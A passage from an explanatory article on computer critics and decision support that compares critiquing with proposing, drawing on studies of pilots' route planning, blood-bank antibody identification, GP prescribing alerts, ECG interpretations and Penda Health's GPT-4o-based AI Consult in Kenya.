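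In this strategy, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, a person discards an option for failing one criterion instead of weighing all its merits against those of the alternatives. People can do this even when no computer proposes a route. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked each next navigation point to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the west was clearly better. Another sketcher went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. Drawing their own routes protected most of the sketchers from this particular bad route, but it did not reliably lead them to good ones.

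### What pilots noticed when they drew the route themselves

Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation of these results, because a designer can't learn from it what to change. They base their own explanation on a decision in Case 1, where a pilot going north around the storm reached a navigation point and could either continue along the storm's northern side or start turning south towards the destination.

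The pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose the next leg, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. The close-up showed that the shorter leg passed near the storm's forecast position. They then considered that the storm might move farther than predicted, and most of them stayed north for longer. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 approved the finished route after looking at it on the national map, where it seemed to clear the storm. They could have zoomed in too, but their task didn't require it.

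The researchers had made the same oversight. They had predicted that pilots given a ready-made route would think less about forecast uncertainty, but did not realise before the experiment that this would matter in Case 1.

The following table gives the number of pilots in each group of ten who drew more than one class of route.

| Case | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
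| 2: Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4: Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Pilots given a ready-made proposal considered fewer alternatives in the first two cases, but not in the last two. They paid less attention to uncertainty in both Case 1 and Case 3. In Case 3, the automatic group considered the most alternatives but also chose the bad route most often, so the number of alternatives would have been a misleading measure of engagement.

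Whether the computer proposed a route automatically or only on request seems to have mattered less. The constraints group had to request a route, yet its choices were close to those of the automatic group in the first three cases. One pilot in the constraints group looked at the weather in Case 1 and decided to go north before he asked the computer for a route. When the route appeared, he remarked, "That looks like about what I would have in mind," and accepted it without drawing another. His own plan was rough and lacked the detail that would have exposed the risk. Designs that ask the person for a plan first may have the same weakness if they accept a one-word answer.

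### Brittleness and the person as a safeguard

Case 3 is an example of brittleness, the failure of a system in situations its designers did not foresee or allow for. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, list four causes. Designers may be unable to anticipate every situation. They may knowingly use a simplified model to save time or money, or because the technology allows nothing better. They may misjudge how the system will behave in some situations, or they may fail to build what they intended. The Test Bed treats forecasts as certain, which is a simplification of the second kind.

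The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but this works only if the person can still recognise a bad recommendation after seeing it. The 1997 paper concludes that a recommendation shown early in people's own evaluation of a problem can influence how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. When the recommendation is poor, it can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The paper draws on the 30 pilots and on 27 airline dispatchers, who took part in what *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes as an identical experiment. Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to pilots, but the evidence still covers only one program and one kind of task.

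Layton and colleagues point out that the sketchers also made poor choices and that looking for a good route by hand could take too long in an emergency, so they do not conclude that people should always draft their own plans. They suggest that the computer could display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm, which would add a critic that could check the computer's routes as well as the pilot's. They did not test either idea with the pilots, but the same research group built a critic for blood bank technologists who identify antibodies.

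They also warned that pilots shown several routes might fixate on those and miss a better one. Something similar happened in a later test of a military planning program.

### Military planners who drafted first

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, tested whether the brittleness result would hold in another field. Weasel is a program that lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given the terrain and the planner's assumptions. Eighteen people with military experience each worked through three scenarios. In the third, Weasel's list left out arrangements in which the enemy defended every line of approach.

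Each participant used three procedures, one per scenario. In two of the procedures, participants wrote a list by hand before seeing Weasel's, then either chose between the two lists or revised their own. In the third, they saw Weasel's list first. Two experts in battlefield strategy scored the results.

Participants scored higher overall when they had access to Weasel's lists. Those with less experience gained the most, while those with at least six years in the forces showed no significant change. Even in the third scenario, average quality did not fall. But five participants made the same omission as Weasel, and three of them were experts. Only one participant had made it when working by hand.

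Four of the five had drafted their own list first. Two of the three procedures required a first draft, so about two-thirds of all participants would have written one, and the result doesn't show that drafting first made things worse. But it gives no sign that drafting first protected them either. Only one handmade list had contained the omission, so at least three of the four had probably given up a sounder draft after seeing the computer's answer. This matters for human-first designs, which rely on an independent plan like theirs to protect people from a bad recommendation.

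Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan. A planner can add the missing item and keep the rest, but a pilot who accepts a bad route has no backup. Five people are too few to confirm this, but the difference seems plausible.

### Hints before a plan exists

A more recent experiment tested a way to direct pilots' attention to the details without making them draw anything. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied diversions, in which a flight can't reach its destination and the crew must choose another airport. Thirty-two professional pilots made a series of these decisions with different versions of an assistant. One version recommended up to three airports once the pilot had reported the type of emergency. Another gave no recommendations but continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports, such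 as a wet runway, even while the flight was going normally. A third combined the two, and in a fourth condition the pilots had no AI.

The researchers expected the continuous hints to reduce overreliance but slow the pilots down. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later summary of the study, reports that the hints led to less overreliance than recommendations did and that decisions took about as long. Pilots with hints also thought more about matters outside the system's criteria. They decided faster with both hints and recommendations, presumably because they already knew the state of the airports when the recommendations appeared.

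This fits Layton and colleagues' explanation of their own results, because the hints made pilots look at individual airports before any finished answer was available. However, the hints described the options and did not respond to a plan, so they were not critiques. A pilot who misjudged the importance of a wet runway would have received no objection.

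## Blood bank technologists given computer critiques

Philip Smith, one of the researchers behind the flight-planning experiment, also worked on a program that did critique people's plans. The Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, critiqued the work of medical technologists, the laboratory staff who identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. Smith's group at Ohio State University tested critiques against no help, and also against a computer that did part of the work itself. The second test directly compared critiquing with a form of proposing.

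### Finding an antibody by elimination

Red blood cells carry antigens, molecules on their surface that differ from person to person. Someone who has had a transfusion or a pregnancy may have made antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack. If donated blood carries one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the donated cells, and the reaction can kill the patient. Matching the A, B, O and Rh groups does not rule this out. According to Smith's popular article *Computers to aid blood typing*, a patient may have any of more than 400 other antibodies, although fewer than one person in ten has an unusual one.

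To find antibodies, the technologist tests the patient's serum or plasma, the liquid part of the blood, against a panel of red cells with known antigens, as described in a hospital's *Antibody Identification Protocols* (2010). If the cells clump, the patient probably has an antibody against an antigen on them. If a cell doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the antibodies that would have reacted with it. Testing enough cells should leave only one or two candidates.

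A technologist can wrongly rule out an antibody that is present. People inherit two copies of each blood group gene, and a cell with only one copy for an antigen may react weakly or not at all with the matching antibody. The invented panel below illustrates this with three candidate antibodies, against the antigens K, Fya and s. The patient actually has a weak antibody against s.

| Test cell | Copies for K | Copies for Fya | Copies for s | Reaction |
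|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Clumping |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | None |

Cell 1 safely rules out the antibody against K. A hurried technologist might use it to rule out the antibody against s as well, although the cell has only one copy of the gene for s. Cell 2 then seems to leave the antibody against Fya as the only explanation. If the technologist stops there, the hospital will look for blood without Fya, and that blood may well carry s. If the technologist goes on, cell 3 rules out the antibody against Fya too. No candidate is left, so there must be a mistake, but it was made two steps earlier, at cell 1.

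### Comments during the work

AIDA compared the technologist's marks with its own rules for solving a case. It checked for wrong rule-outs, skipped steps and conclusions that did not fit the data, and it interrupted when it found one. The group also built a teaching version, the Transfusion Medicine Tutor. Miller, Smith and colleagues (1993), in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science*, describe how the tutor handled such errors. (This is a different Miller from the anaesthetist who wrote ATTENDING.)

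Students chose which tests to see, and the results appeared on the screen much as they would on a paper worksheet. They then used colours to mark each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed. The marks saved students from writing these judgements down and gave the program a record of their reasoning. Unlike ATTENDING, the tutor could get the student's plan from work the student was doing anyway.

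If a student ruled out the antibody against s using a cell from a donor with one copy of the s gene, as in the invented example, the program immediately displayed a message. It explained that such a cell may show no reaction even when the antibody is present, and that a cell from a donor with two copies would be safer. The program responded the same way when a student ruled out the antibody against Fya using enzyme-treated cells, because the enzymes destroy that reaction.

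These errors are easy to detect because each breaks a rule that applies to a single mark. The tutor also checked whether the student's final answer was plausible, based on how often that answer occurs in the population and how likely the test results would be if it were true. For example, an antibody against the antigen K1 is unlikely to react strongly only in the first, immediate stage of testing.

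Both checks matter because a rare answer can fit the results well and still be wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of one answer over another equal the ratio of how common they are times the ratio of how well they predict the results. If one answer is 20 times rarer than another but predicts the results 4 times better, it is still 5 times less likely.

An expert who worked with the group called implausible answers "unicorns" and advised students who reached one to go back and check more closely. A program can give this modest kind of critique without working out the right answer. Rare antibodies do exist, so some of these warnings will be false alarms, but the student then only has to check again. The tutor included "garden-path" cases in which practising technologists had ended up with a unicorn.

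More advanced students could also ask for the computer's interpretation of the results on the screen. They were instructed to mark their own conclusions first. The tutor was partly a differential critic, because it then put arrows only under the antibodies they had failed to mark correctly. This spared students from reading about what they already knew.

Miller and colleagues argue that immediate help has much more impact than the same information in a summary at the end of the case. They had not yet tested this, and the tutor provided both. The structure of the task supports their argument, because a wrong rule-out changes which candidates the technologist considers next and which further cells seem worth testing. A late comment may therefore require redoing most of the case. In a task whose steps depend less on one another, a summary might work just as well and would interrupt less.

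### Critiques compared with no help

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases. One group had AIDA's critiques and the other had no decision support. Across the four cases, the group with critiques made significantly fewer wrong identifications (p < 0.000005).

The p-value rules out luck as a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't measure how many patients would benefit. The trial also doesn't show that critiquing is better than proposing, because a program that displayed the right antibodies might also have done better than no help on the cases it could solve. Still, Guerlain and colleagues were right to call theirs one of the few studies to evaluate critiquing with practitioners on real-world tasks. In the evaluation of TraumaTIQ, for example, no doctor had used the program's comments.

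AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover one of the four cases, so that case tested the program's brittleness, as the flight between two storms did. There was a trend towards better performance among the technologists who received critiques, even though the program handled the case poorly. The evidence from this one case is much weaker than the evidence from all four together, which produced the very small p-value. Still, it gives no sign that the faulty program made people perform worse, as a designer might fear.

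Guerlain and colleagues attribute this to the technologists solving the case themselves, which lets the computer check their reasoning and means that "the human has a basis for judging the computer's reasoning". A critic with incomplete rules may miss an error, which leaves the technologist roughly where they would be without the computer, provided they don't take the lack of criticism as approval. It may also flag a correct step as wrong, but the technologist has just made that step and probably remembers the reason for it. Because some of its rules will still be sound, a critic that cannot solve a difficult case may still catch a careless rule-out along the way.

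A program that completes a step with the same incomplete rules does more damage. If it wrongly rules out an antibody, it marks the worksheet before the technologist has considered that antibody, and nothing draws attention to the error. To find it, the technologist has to repeat the work that the program was supposed to save.

This explanation is convincing up to a point, but it does not easily account for the military planners who used Weasel. Most of those who repeated the program's omission did so even though they had lists of their own to judge it by. One possible reason for the difference, which neither experiment tested, is that AIDA's users had less to judge at once. AIDA objected to particular steps, while Weasel gave its users a whole list to compare with their own. It is easier to defend one mark on a worksheet than to work out which of two long lists has a gap.

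### Critiques compared with automatic completion

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) directly compares the two approaches in a pilot study of 32 certified medical technologists. In one version, the computer completed subtasks when the technologist asked. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored and critiqued their work. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the version that completed subtasks.

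If the figure is a relative increase, there were about 26 errors with automatic completion for every 20 with critiques. If it is in percentage points, the difference is much larger, and an error rate of 20% with critiques would become 49% with automatic completion. On either reading, there were fewer errors with critiques.

A completed subtask is a narrower proposal than a finished flight route. Errors rose even though the technologist still had to combine the results and name the antibody, and could choose not to use the automatic function. The reason may be the one Layton and colleagues gave for the pilots, that people notice more when they have to work through the details. A technologist who rules out antibodies by hand has to look at each cell, and may notice a faint reaction or a single copy that a completed worksheet doesn't highlight.

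The two versions, however, differed both in who performed the subtasks and in whether the computer checked the technologist's work. People using the critiquing version may have made fewer errors because they stayed more involved, because the program caught their slips, or both. If checking was the main cause, a program could complete the routine steps and then critique the person's conclusions, saving time while keeping most of the benefit, but this hybrid would fail if involvement was the main cause. Testing it would take a third group with both automatic completion and critiques, and more than 32 people.

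Laboratories can now buy software that interprets the whole panel. *Performance Evaluation of the New Integrated Antibody Identification Software IH-AbID* (2023), from the manufacturer Bio-Rad, reports tests at two sites on 40 leftover patient samples and eight more that the company supplied. In 92% of comparisons, the software's identifications strictly agreed with those of a human operator who interpreted the same results without seeing the software's answers. This figure describes the software alone and does not predict how a technologist will perform after seeing its answer, which matters most in the 8% of comparisons where the software and the operator differed.

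### How far the results carry

Antibody identification is unusually well suited to computer critiques because the field has an agreed procedure, and a program can often judge, without knowing the final answer, whether a technologist was right to rule out one antibody. Experts may disagree about whether a cell with one copy of the antigen's gene is good enough for ruling out an antibody, but they can write down the rule they disagree about. ATTENDING, which critiqued anaesthetists' plans, needed a much broader standard. AIDA's success is therefore good evidence for critiquing in tasks whose steps have right and wrong answers, but weaker evidence for other tasks.

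The same clear rules make the task easy to teach, and critiques seem to have helped students learn it. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* (online 2020) reports that 15 students whose instructor used the tutor went from 0% to 87% correct, while a control group improved by 20%. The gain came from the instructor and the program together. It is still relevant to the worry that people lose skills when they work with a machine, because these students were practising the skill while the program corrected them. A student in Miller and colleagues' earlier classroom trials remarked, "You don't have to do what it tells you".

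Ordinary laboratory work also differs from four test cases. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (online 2020) describes a year in which researchers reviewed 1,057 antibody investigations and found 41 procedural errors (3.9%), meaning failures to follow the laboratory's protocol, but no misidentifications. Finding none in 1,057 is compatible with a true misidentification rate of up to about 1 in 350, so misidentifications were clearly rare, though they may still have been possible. In experiments, by contrast, both students and working technologists sometimes missed an antibody or named the wrong one.

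A critic that prevents many errors on difficult test cases may therefore prevent very few in a year of routine work. Suppose that laboratory had used a critic that flagged all 41 procedural errors and raised a false alarm in 5% of the other 1,016 investigations. It would have produced about 92 flags, more than half of them false, and none would have corrected a wrong identification. The 41 true flags could still have been worth having, since following the protocol protects patients in the unusual case where a shortcut fails. But after a year of flags that never changed an answer, a technologist might reasonably have begun to read them less carefully.

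## Prescribing alerts and other automatic comments on doctors' orders

To use ATTENDING, a doctor had to decide to consult it and then enter a plan. Electronic prescribing removed both steps. An order typed into a computer is already a plan, and software can compare it with a set of rules and the patient's record before anyone acts on it. If the software finds a conflict, it displays a message, for example that two drugs interact or that a dose is too high. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) counts such drug safety alerts among the most widespread forms of decision support.

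### Turning a guideline into a criticism

Clinical guidelines list recommended treatments, but an AI critic has to respond when a doctor prescribes something else. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* works through an example from type 2 diabetes. The guideline recommends metformin first and, if that fails, an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor, which slows the digestion of carbohydrates. Combining the two stages of treatment with three kinds of prescription gives six situations, three of which call for a comment.

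| Doctor prescribes | Patient needs a first treatment | Patient needs a second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin | No comment | No comment |
| Alpha-glucosidase inhibitor | This is a second-line drug; metformin comes first | No comment |
| Any other drug | Not recommended; metformin comes first | Not recommended; metformin comes first, then the inhibitor |

Both comments in the middle column recommend metformin, but they correct different mistakes. One doctor has chosen a recommended drug too early, and the other has chosen a drug that the guideline doesn't recommend at either stage.

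An earlier version of this French software, ASTI, could not make that distinction. It was a differential critic and worked out the recommended drugs without considering the doctor's choice. In preliminary tests it was good at detecting departures from the guideline. But when a doctor prescribed the inhibitor too early, it could only report that metformin was recommended, which is in effect a proposal that arrives after the order. The later version converts each recommendation into rules with their own explanations, so the message can address the doctor's choice.

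The developers also had to write down things that guidelines omit because every doctor knows them, such as that a doctor can reasonably lower the dose of a drug that causes side effects. They then tested the software on more than 2,000 made-up cases covering five guidelines. The tests assumed the guidelines were correct, so they measured whether the comments matched the guidelines, not whether patients would benefit.

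### HyperCritic and the medical record

ASTI prompted doctors for some facts that were missing from the record, such as whether an earlier drug had worked. HyperCritic, the Dutch program for reviewing blood pressure treatment, used only what general practitioners (GPs) had already typed into their electronic records, as Van der Lei (1991) describes in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*.

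HyperCritic first identified what the GP had done at each visit, such as starting or continuing a drug. It then ran four checks on each action. It looked for conditions that made the action unsafe and checked that the GP had done any necessary preparation, such as testing kidney function before prescribing an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug. It also checked for routine monitoring, such as measuring potassium in patients who take thiazides, and for side effects.

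To evaluate the program, the researchers asked eight physicians to review the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. They estimated that this would take each physician 25 to 35 hours, or more than an hour per patient, so few clinics could do such a review routinely. The physicians first wrote comments independently and then judged a combined list of everyone's comments. For 260 of the 468 comments, at least six of the eight physicians agreed that the comment was correct.

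HyperCritic reproduced 118 of those 260 comments, or 45%. The main reasons for the omissions were missing data in the records, a lack of medical consensus and gaps in the program's knowledge base. One patient, for example, had a severe blow to the head, which can temporarily raise blood pressure. HyperCritic didn't flag this possible cause because it covered which tests a GP should order but had no model of what causes high blood pressure.

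Within its limited field, however, HyperCritic did better than every physician, scoring 0.62 on an index of merit while they scored between 0.30 and 0.56. It could do so because the physicians noticed different things, and each failed to make many comments that they and their colleagues accepted on seeing them. A program that runs the same checks at every visit has an advantage at this kind of work, but not on matters outside its rules, where HyperCritic missed a good deal.

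A comment can be medically correct and still be of no use to the doctor. In an earlier study, van der Lei and colleagues asked doctors why they considered some human reviewers' comments irrelevant. Some reviewers had misunderstood what the doctor was trying to do. In other cases the doctor disagreed with the medical reasoning, accepted the principle but wanted to adapt it to the practice, or thought the advice made no difference to the decision. Misunderstandings are especially likely when the reviewer has only the record, because doctors tend to write down what they did but not why. For example, a prescription for high blood pressure may not mention the condition. The same problem arose when TraumaTIQ inferred a trauma team's goals from the team's orders.

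Van der Lei worried that false alarms would antagonize doctors, so he prioritized the relevance of HyperCritic's comments over their number. But HyperCritic reviewed past visits, so the evaluation couldn't show whether GPs would change anything in response to the comments.

### The AsthmaCritic trial

*Computerized Critiquing Integrated with Daily Clinical Practice Affects Physicians' Behaviour* (Kuilboer and colleagues, 2006) tested this with a successor program, AsthmaCritic. The program used newly revised Dutch guidelines to check the care of patients with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Thirty-two of the 141 practices in the Delft region took part. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to use AsthmaCritic and 16 to work as usual. They then compared how each practice's behaviour changed between a five-month baseline period and the following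 five months.

AsthmaCritic started automatically once the GP had entered the details of a visit, and took about half a minute to analyse the record. GPs could wait for the result or carry on working. If they carried on, a message on the patient's record showed that comments were available. They could read the comments later or ignore them.

The clearest changes were among patients aged 12 to 39:

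| Average over five months, ages 12–39 | Usual care: before, after | AsthmaCritic: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with the practice, per patient | 2.21, 2.21 | 2.24, 2.44 |
| Peak flow measurements, per 100 patients | 2.6, 3.3 | 3.4, 8.4 |
| Cromoglycate prescriptions, per 1,000 patients | 10.5, 9.9 | 8.7, 4.1 |

The revised guidelines put more emphasis on peak flow, a simple test of how fast a patient can breathe out, and restricted the use of cromoglycate, an asthma drug. All three differences between the groups were statistically significant. Lung function tests also increased significantly in children under 12. In patients over 40, contacts, tests and prescriptions did not change significantly.

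The researchers made 28 comparisons, covering seven kinds of behaviour in four age groups. Five were statistically significant, more than the one or two expected by chance, and all five changes were in the direction the guidelines recommend. AsthmaCritic therefore probably changed what GPs did, although they still recorded a peak flow measurement for few of their patients.

Some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, since some GPs may have started to record measurements that they used to take without writing down. GPs with AsthmaCritic also began to enter more of their measurements as coded data, which the program could read, instead of free text. That switch would not affect the totals, because Kuilboer and colleagues counted both forms. The trial didn't measure whether patients' health improved.

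GPs mostly ignored the program. It produced feedback 10,863 times, and they looked at 32% of it, for a median of nine seconds. It criticized something in 97% of cases, so a notice of waiting comments gave a GP almost no reason to think this patient's care was unusual. Many of the patients had presumably come about something other than their lung disease. Kuilboer and colleagues defend commenting at such visits on the grounds that many people with chronic lung disease see a doctor about it only when it gets worse.

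GPs left two-thirds of the feedback unread, so it is a little surprising that their behaviour changed at all. They may have learned the new guidelines from the first few comments and had less need of the rest. If so, AsthmaCritic worked partly by teaching them, and its effect might have continued after they stopped using it.

### Advice that appears unasked and advice on request

AsthmaCritic ran without a request from the GP. To use HT-Advisor, an older critic of blood pressure treatment, doctors had to dial in to the American Medical Association's computer network and submit the case. In trials, advice that appears automatically has generally worked better than advice doctors must request.

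Pearson, Moxey and colleagues (2009), in *Do computerised clinical decision support systems for prescribing change practice?*, reviewed 56 studies, 50 of them randomized, and counted those that found significant improvements in at least half of their prescribing outcomes. Among systems that advised doctors before they had chosen a drug, 12 of the 20 that gave advice unasked met this standard, compared with none of the three that doctors had to consult. Among systems for monitoring existing treatment, the figures were 6 of 11 and 2 of 11. These numbers are small, but Pearson and colleagues note that earlier reviews found the same pattern. One of those reviews, by Kawamoto and colleagues in 2005, also found benefits from giving advice as part of normal work, at the time and place of the decision.

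This result does not favour critiquing over proposing, because either kind of advice can appear unasked or on request:

| | Appears unasked | Appears on request |
|---|---|---|
| Critique of the person's plan | AsthmaCritic | HT-Advisor |
| Plan proposed by the computer | Automatic version of the flight-planning program | Constraints version of the flight-planning program |

Pearson and colleagues also compared systems that gave advice after the doctor had chosen a drug with systems that gave it before, which is closer to comparing critiquing with proposing. Of those that advised after the choice, 7 of 12 (58%) met the researchers' standard, compared with 12 of 26 (46%) of those that advised before it. They take this as some indication that later advice is more effective. However, all 12 systems in the first group gave advice unasked, while the second group included six that doctors had to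 consult or whose approach was mixed or unclear, and none of those six succeeded. Among the systems that gave advice unasked, later advice had no advantage, with success rates of 60% before the choice and 58% after it.

The two groups also gave different kinds of advice. Systems that advised before the doctor chose might recommend starting a cholesterol drug or giving a vaccine. The successful systems that advised afterwards mostly warned of dangers or adjusted details such as the length of a course, which is easier for a doctor to accept than a change of treatment. *Effectiveness of computerized clinical decision support systems for asthma* summarizes a one-year Dutch trial with 53 GPs, in which messages against prescribing a drug sometimes influenced GPs but messages in favour did not. The effect was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that objections work better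 than suggestions.

The average benefit of decision support is modest. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) cites an analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the proportion of patients who received the desired care by 5.8%, with wide variation. It also cites a review of 162 randomized trials in which the more successful systems tended to make doctors give reasons for overriding them, a requirement that ONCOCIN's users had complained about. The requirement may work even though doctors dislike it. Another possible explanation is that designers ask for reasons mainly where the danger is greatest and an alert would be persuasive anyway.

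### Alert fatigue

An alert that appears unasked and is hard to dismiss may work well on its own, but a hospital may have hundreds of them. Sutton and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many insignificant alerts start to dismiss alerts regardless of importance. Warnings about drug interactions can easily cause this. Up to 65% of inpatients receive at least one potentially harmful combination of drugs, so a program that flagged every such combination could raise an alarm for most patients on a ward.

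A common measure of the problem is the override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss without changing the order. This rate is hard to interpret on its own. A doctor may override a warning because it doesn't apply to the patient, because a blood test already planned will make the drug combination safe, or because the doctor no longer reads warnings. If 90% of alerts are useless, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be using excellent judgement. Reviewers have to decide case by case whether each override was appropriate, just as reliance experiments separate good advice from bad. They also need to review accepted alerts, since a doctor who obeys a false alarm may withhold a useful drug.

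One remedy is to grade alerts by severity, so that only the most dangerous conflicts interrupt the doctor and the others appear as less prominent notes. AI Consult's green, yellow and red alerts follow the same idea. Sutton and colleagues recommend giving priority to critical alerts and adapting them to the doctor's specialty. They also recommend that interaction checks use laboratory results and the times the patient takes each drug, which should prevent some false alarms. An American government office has compiled a list of high-priority interactions, and systems in Britain, Belgium and South Korea have adopted it to varying degrees.

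Grading helps only if doctors read a larger share of the alerts that remain. To use invented numbers, suppose a program raises 100 warnings a week, five of which matter, and doctors read a third of them at random. On average, they will see 1.7 of the five. Now suppose the program interrupts them for only 15 warnings, including four of the five that matter. If doctors read 80% of these, they will see about three that matter. If they still read only a third, they will see 1.3 on average, slightly fewer than before.

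It also does nothing about alerts that never appear. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital program that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had had their spleens removed, because these patients are prone to serious infections. The program looked for the operation in each patient's list of problems. The list omitted the operation for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned it, so no reminder appeared for them. A doctor who relied on the reminders would have had no sign that one was missing.

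### Wrong readings on electrocardiograms

Some automatic comments are proposals. For example, many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity, print a suggested reading on the tracing. The doctor can therefore see the computer's answer before forming their own.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a randomized trial in which residents, doctors still in specialist training, all read the same ECG, either with a wrong computer reading or without one. The wrong reading had no effect on how they interpreted the ECG. But 30% of the residents who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not see it.

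The difference remained among residents who had read the ECG as showing a poor blood supply to the heart. Of these, 54% recommended the procedure with the wrong computer reading and 25% without it. The computer's answer may have made them more confident in a conclusion they had reached anyway. The trial used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be very different with another. Even so, the result shows that the usual way of measuring overreliance can miss harm, because a study that scored only the residents' readings would have found none.

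Wrong suggestions can also change how doctors read an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with unaided reading.

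*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 ECGs from ordinary practice and found that physicians had changed about 30% of the automated readings. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show whether they changed the right ones.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish study of primary care, checked the readings of 988 patients whom the computer had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. Doctors often treat both disorders with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 patients. The doctor failed to correct it in 36 of them, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately as a result. The study had no comparison group without computer readings, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistake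 on their own.

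## AI Consult: a language model that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

Prescribing alerts cover only the problems someone has written a rule for. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, met this limit before it began using language models. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees to its electronic medical record that reminded clinicians how to handle some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other efforts to improve care. But the reminders were narrow in scope, and clinicians still often fell short in taking histories, making diagnoses and planning treatment.

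Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients of every age on their own. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. Penda wanted a critic that could comment on any illness its patients might have.

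### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, was a button in the medical record. A clinician who pressed it chose a type of feedback, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, commented on the notes so far. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues put this version's uptake at about 60%.

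Some clinicians told Obong'o's team that they pressed the button only for complex or unclear cases. The researchers concluded that a tool of this kind is prone to underuse because overconfident clinicians don't ask for help. DxCON, a 1980s program that critiqued scan orders, had the same weakness.

Clinicians who did ask for the model's advice often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. The physicians saw a safety concern in the initial notes of 547 visits. In only 118 of these (22%) did clinicians fully or partly remove the risk after reading the advice. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared in the final notes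 of 67 of them (58%).

Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the two percentages measure different things. When the researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as AI Consult endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing after such an endorsement counts as having followed harmful advice, while following helpful advice usually takes some work. Inertia may therefore explain part of the gap. The endorsements are still failures of the critic, because it missed an error and may have made the clinician more confident in it.

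In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five key fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical concerns, opens a box that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then continue without changing the plan.

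OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. GPT-4o flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

Njeri's example comes from earlier in a consultation. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. AI Consult could prompt this check because it comments on each stage of the consultation as the clinician records it, not only on the prescription.

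AI Consult mainly critiques clinicians' work, but the action it suggests is a small proposal. In the later trial, clinicians could also copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record.

### Timing and thresholds

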